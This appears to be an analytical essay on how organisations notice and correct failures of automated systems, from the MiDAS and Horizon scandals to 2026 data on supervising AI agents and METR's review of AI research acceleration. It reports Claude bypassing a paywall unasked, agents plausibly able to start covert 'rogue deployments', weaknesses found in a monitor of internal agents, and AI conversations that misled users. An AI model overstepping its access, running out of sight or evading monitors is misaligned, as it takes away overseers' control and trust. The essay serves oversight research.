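In all three public scandals, somebody noticed the problem early, but deciding to stop took much longer. A judge or subpostmaster noticing a fault doesn't mean the organization understood it. But the warnings did reach people who could have investigated, so better monitoring alone probably wouldn't have been enough.

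Organizations that automated more of the work didn't take longer to decide to correct course. Michigan stopped MiDAS in fifteen months, although the system had taken over nearly everything a fraud department does. The Post Office took at least fifteen years to decide about Horizon, which had taken over only the bookkeeping part of a subpostmaster's job. The organizations' interests seem to have mattered more than how much they automated. Michigan and Australia were collecting money from the mistakes, and the Post Office had won hundreds of convictions that would be in doubt if it admitted that Horizon was unreliable.

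The size of the unit may have mattered more for how quickly the harm became permanent. Because MiDAS covered every step through to collection, a mistaken finding could become a final debt after 30 days and lead to seized tax refunds without an official opening the file. A person at any of those steps might have slowed the process. A claimant who had moved and never saw the notice could pass the point of no return on day 31, while the agency could still change course easily. The recovery-time model discussed earlier tracks only the organization's ability to do the work, so it would not show when the harm to claimants becomes permanent.

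Money can't undo some of the consequences either. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible childcare benefit fraud from 2013 to 2019. Frimpong reports that the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In more than 1,600 instances, youth-protection services took children from their homes as the families' finances collapsed.

We can't infer from these few cases how long correction usually takes. We know about them because they went on for so long and hurt so many people. Governments don't hold royal commissions into a bad formula that an agency fixed in its second week, or into mistakes that nobody has discovered yet. The typical delay could be much shorter than in these cases, or longer.

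The software was also simple. The Michigan court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". A modern AI agent could read a faxed form, and might well ask a claimant why her wages stopped in February. But it could also justify a wrong decision with a convincing explanation that a judge would find harder to see through than MiDAS's vague notices.

Competition was mostly absent too. Nobody in Michigan could switch to another unemployment agency, so managers didn't lose customers when they treated people badly. They also had no cheaper rival to worry about when they put staff back in charge. Klarna had cheaper rivals and customers who could leave, and it responded to complaints about quality while keeping most of the savings. An insurer would probably do the same about problems its customers could see, but customers often can't tell that a claim was wrongly refused.

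### Corrections from outside

Outsiders did much of the correcting in each of the public scandals. In Michigan, judges, legal advocates and local reporters raised the problem while officials were still praising MiDAS. When Michigan Public published *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015), three days after the switch-off, officials were still saying that the system saved money and rooted out fraud. A court case ended Robodebt. Subpostmasters needed journalists, forensic accountants and their own lawsuit to establish what the Post Office could have found out by comparing its branches.

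A right of appeal wasn't enough by itself to protect people the Michigan agency accused. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court listed five stages of review available to them, but many learned of the accusation only after the deadline for the first stage had passed. Appealing on time didn't always help either. Grant Bauserman received a fraud finding in December 2014 and protested within the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015 and cancelled the finding only that September. His lawsuit led to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), which held that people in his position could sue the state for damages.

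The Michigan judges could correct MiDAS because claimants brought them information that the system had never used. In one case, a man had faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a system that MiDAS couldn't read. An automated tribunal using the same database as MiDAS would have missed the form too and probably confirmed the finding. If the agency and the tribunal used the same AI model, they might also share mistakes unrelated to missing records, as the copies of one model did in Anthropic's experiments.

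Human courts can have this problem too. Criminal courts convicted subpostmasters for years because they accepted Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Much of the evidence came from the Post Office, even though the courts were independent of it.

Automation could also make outside bodies better at catching such failures. Michigan's backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 in April 2015, but how rarely judges upheld fraud findings only became clear from an audit the following year. A program that tracked the results of appeals could have revealed the problem in the first few months. It would have had to report to someone who could order the agency to stop. The appeal judges ruled on one claimant at a time and didn't give such an order.

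## AI at work in 2025 and 2026, and the warning signs

Usage figures measure how much people work with AI, but give little information about who makes the decisions. Records of how people supervise AI agents are more useful, but they come mostly from programming and from one AI company.

### Who uses AI

Programmers have gone furthest in working with AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) reports that 47% of developers used AI tools daily in 2025 and that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent.

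Such figures don't show whether people or AI make the decisions. The Google figure would be the same whether engineers read all of the code AI wrote or hardly any of it. An insurer would count as an AI user whether one clerk asked a chatbot to tidy a letter or AI agents settled every claim.

Counting users can also make automation look as if it is falling. Suppose 40 of an insurer's 100 employees handle claims and use AI every day, and nobody else does. Daily use is 40%. If agents then replace all 40 handlers, daily use falls to zero, although the insurer has automated far more of its work.

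A count of jobs would reveal that change, but not whether the agents may refuse a claim or have to ask a person first.

None of these measures would identify a department run by agents or a firm where AI makes the management decisions. The AI-run businesses described earlier are still experiments.

### How programmers supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

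Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight. They approve fewer individual actions, but they watch what the agent does and step in when something goes wrong. That may be a good way to supervise a program that anyone can test, but Bainbridge thought people do this kind of watching badly because their attention fades when little happens.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of user attention than it looks. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input. If their turns last twice as long as newcomers' turns, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per hour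 than newcomers make at 5%.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so users were probably giving the agent more autonomy as they came to trust it.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. People therefore seem to check less on complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

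Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Anthropic could examine these actions only one at a time, so the figure doesn't measure the risk of slow failure, which consists of many steps that people could have reversed. For example, an insurer can reverse a wrongful refusal only until the claimant gives up.

Anthropic staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The drop could mean that the agent had improved or that staff had stopped paying attention. Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favors the first explanation. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so this evidence depends partly on an AI's assessment of its own work.

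Claude limited its own independence to some extent by asking for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Ide and Talamàs's model of management assumes that agents always know when they are stuck. Claude seems to know some of the time, though Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

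About half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that supervision may change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. It also argues that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, but a person who has to approve every action probably will soon stop reading what they approve.

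### Users who don't notice a problem

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, but that is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

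Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about programming, where people use agents most.

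The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe risks became more common from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People were discussing personal topics more, but these risks also became more common within those topics. The rise could still come from a change in who leaves ratings. For example, as models improve, fewer people will rate a conversation just to complain about an ordinary mistake.

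Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Those who had adopted false beliefs were also more satisfied than average, but those who had acted against their own values were less satisfied, probably because many of them had noticed. A company that relied on customer ratings would tend to miss the people who had been misled most successfully. An insurer that relied on complaints would have the same problem, because claimants don't complain when an agent has convinced them that a refusal was fair.

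The study examined private individuals' conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether anyone lost the ability to decide for themselves. Its definition of a loss of power also excludes some lost skills. For example, someone with satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars and still get where they want to go. This definition is sensible for judging a conversation, but recovery time depends on what people can still do when the AI fails.

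### AI companies and their own research

AI companies are probably closer than any other organizations to automating their own core work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside view of one such company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

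The estimate is uncertain. It relies partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

Anthropic is still far from automating its whole organization. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Research sped up while people still held the research jobs. This fits Shah's view that the important changes could happen before AI replaces whole institutions, although faster research doesn't by itself mean that people have lost control.

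Faster AI progress leaves less time to correct course. The insurer in the earlier example had three years before it could no longer recover, and needed eighteen months to decide and rebuild. If those three years were cut to eighteen months, someone would have to notice the problem today. The effect would be smaller in practice, because insurers don't adopt AI as fast as laboratories improve it.

The public can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger, but the redactions mean that the people closest to the automation still control most of what outsiders can learn about it. A check of how Anthropic divided its computing between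 making models more capable and making them safer was also planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached any conclusion.

Anthropic's early warning threshold shows how much room a company has to interpret its numbers. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

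METR published that review on November 5. If its suspicion is correct, the outside warning came at least sixteen weeks late, partly because METR's staff did not start work at Anthropic until August 12. They then took another twelve weeks to study the data and publish. Cotra, who works at METR, goes further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

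Evaluators who worked inside the companies continuously could shorten such delays, if they were independent enough. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But evaluators, like the judges who ruled on Michigan's fraud findings, can say that something is wrong without being able to stop it. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

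METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

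Agents can also overstep during ordinary work. In an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's statement that Claude didn't access any voter registration system or individual voter's records. An insurer's agent could take data from a source it had no permission to use, and the claims it settled would still look normal. To notice, somebody would have to check how the agent did the work as well as the result.

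### Five warning signs

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen ways to track how automation affects AI research and people's control of it. They want to measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation may give researchers more time to check the work, but it also gives them more work to check. If an insurer's reviewers can read 200 claims a day, they can check a fifth of the claims when 1,000 arrive daily, but only a twentieth when 4,000 do.

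Ordinary firms could use simpler measurements, some of which resemble those of Chan and colleagues. The table compares five.

| Warning sign | Where it helps most | Who could measure it | Would it show in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer decisions reviewed by a person | Roles and teams | The firm, from its own records | Probably, if reviews are real |
| Reviewers overruling agents less often | Roles and teams | The firm, or an outside tester who plants errors | Yes with planted errors, otherwise doubtful |
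| Longer recovery time in drills without AI | Teams | The firm, with a regulator watching | Yes, if drills start early and continue |
| Fewer staff able to do the work | Teams and organizations | An outside examiner | Yes, if the tests include unusual cases and new staff |
| More spending approved without a person | Organizations | Auditors and banks | Perhaps too late for the firm, but early enough for others to react |

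The share of decisions that a person reviews is easy to count but also easy to fake. A handler who approves 400 claims in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, yet the records will show that a person reviewed them all. Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks how researchers divide their time, which would reveal such rushed reviews, though employees may object to it. Anthropic's findings on experienced programmers suggest that a falling share of approved actions could also be mistaken for neglect, even where people are watching and stepping in when needed.

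If reviewers overrule the agents less often, that is ambiguous too, because the agents may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful. Planting errors helps to separate the two. Suppose reviewers overrule 10% of decisions one year and catch 80 of 100 planted errors. If real errors are about as easy to catch as planted ones, the agents are wrong 12.5% of the time and 2.5% of decisions go out wrong. The next year, reviewers overrule 2% of decisions and catch 40 of 100 planted errors. The agents are now wrong 5% of the time, but 3% of decisions go out wrong, so the insurer's customers are slightly worse off.

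Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, in which an AI system tries to sabotage research and the company measures how often it catches the attempts. They warn that tests in a safe copy of the workplace may be unrealistic. Bot Mutiny reports on an early exercise along these lines, in which the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

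Drills without AI measure the recovery time most directly. None of the fourteen proposals includes such a drill, though one compares teams with and without AI on the same tasks. A firm can make its result look better by choosing a quiet week, announcing the drill in advance or bringing back retired staff. A short drill also leaves out the growth that trapped the telephone companies, unless it uses the full current workload. The trend matters more than any single result. If a department took two weeks to return to normal one year, six weeks the next and four months the third, the board would have good reason to act while it still could.

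Headcount is a poor guide to how many staff can do the work, because they may only be approving what agents propose. Surveying them isn't much more reliable. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey about AI's usefulness. It objected to the sample size, the questions and their framing, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. An examiner could instead give staff old claims files to settle without AI. The skill-loss studies suggest including unusual cases, since people may remember the routine after forgetting how to think through a strange case. Testing new staff would give an earlier warning, because they may never have learned the work.

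Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. Banks and auditors already see payments, so this measure doesn't depend entirely on what the firm chooses to report. But it does depend on how the firm defines approval. If agents may settle claims of up to $500 alone, and settle 1,000 a day at an average of $400, they spend $400,000 a day that would be missed if only large unsupervised payments were recorded.

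Another of the fourteen proposals, a list of what agents may do without permission, would reveal that limit. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues) suggests scoring the code that runs an agent for how much the agent can affect and how much oversight it allows. A regulator could do this before a firm starts using the agent. Both methods can give an early warning because they show what a system permits, but neither can show whether anyone uses the oversight it allows.

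Chan and colleagues think their measurements work best in combination. That seems right, because more AI in important decisions is less worrying if people still catch planted errors and can still run the department in a drill. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for a whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a single insurer in trouble. They would be more useful for judging whether society as a whole is near Shah's last stage.

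### Whether people would get a warning, and use it

Clarke worried that change could be too fast or too slow for warnings to help. He saw an advantage in speed, arguing that governments and companies would have been more likely to act together on climate change if its effects had appeared sooner.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* raises a different problem. People may not pay for expensive precautions until they have had a clear warning, but if they are good at fixing small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all", and the next failure could be too large to recover from. He wrote this in the second part of the essay, about AI systems that seek influence and behave well until they no longer need to. The same problem applies to slow failure if many small faults have the same cause.

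The insurer shows how that could happen. It apologizes and pays each time a customer complains about a wrongful refusal, so complaints never build up into a scandal, and nobody asks why the agents keep refusing valid claims. The Michigan agency similarly cancelled some of its false fraud findings one at a time while the software kept producing more.

Christiano's argument is a reason to keep records of small failures when fixing them. Air accident investigators fix faults and also study their causes, and airlines stay careful without a medium-sized crash every few years. If the insurer counted its corrected refusals and looked for a common cause, it could get its medium-sized warning from the statistics. This works less well for systems that hide their faults, because the records would contain only the failures people had found.

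Both arguments leave open whether people would respond. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Less than two months later, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's finding. Much of the speed-up came before Amodei's warning, so the finding doesn't show that he ignored it. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, because the companies had been saying for some time that it was happening.

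Clarke advised writing down in advance what the early warnings would look like and building institutions likely to respond to them. Anthropic's threshold was a warning of this kind, but people could still argue about whether 1.97 was close enough to two to count. A threshold is harder to argue with if someone outside the firm does the measuring and everyone knows what must happen when it is crossed. The insurer's board could decide now that if its reviewers catch fewer than 60 of 100 planted errors, the agents will take on no new kinds of claim until the reviewers catch at least 80.
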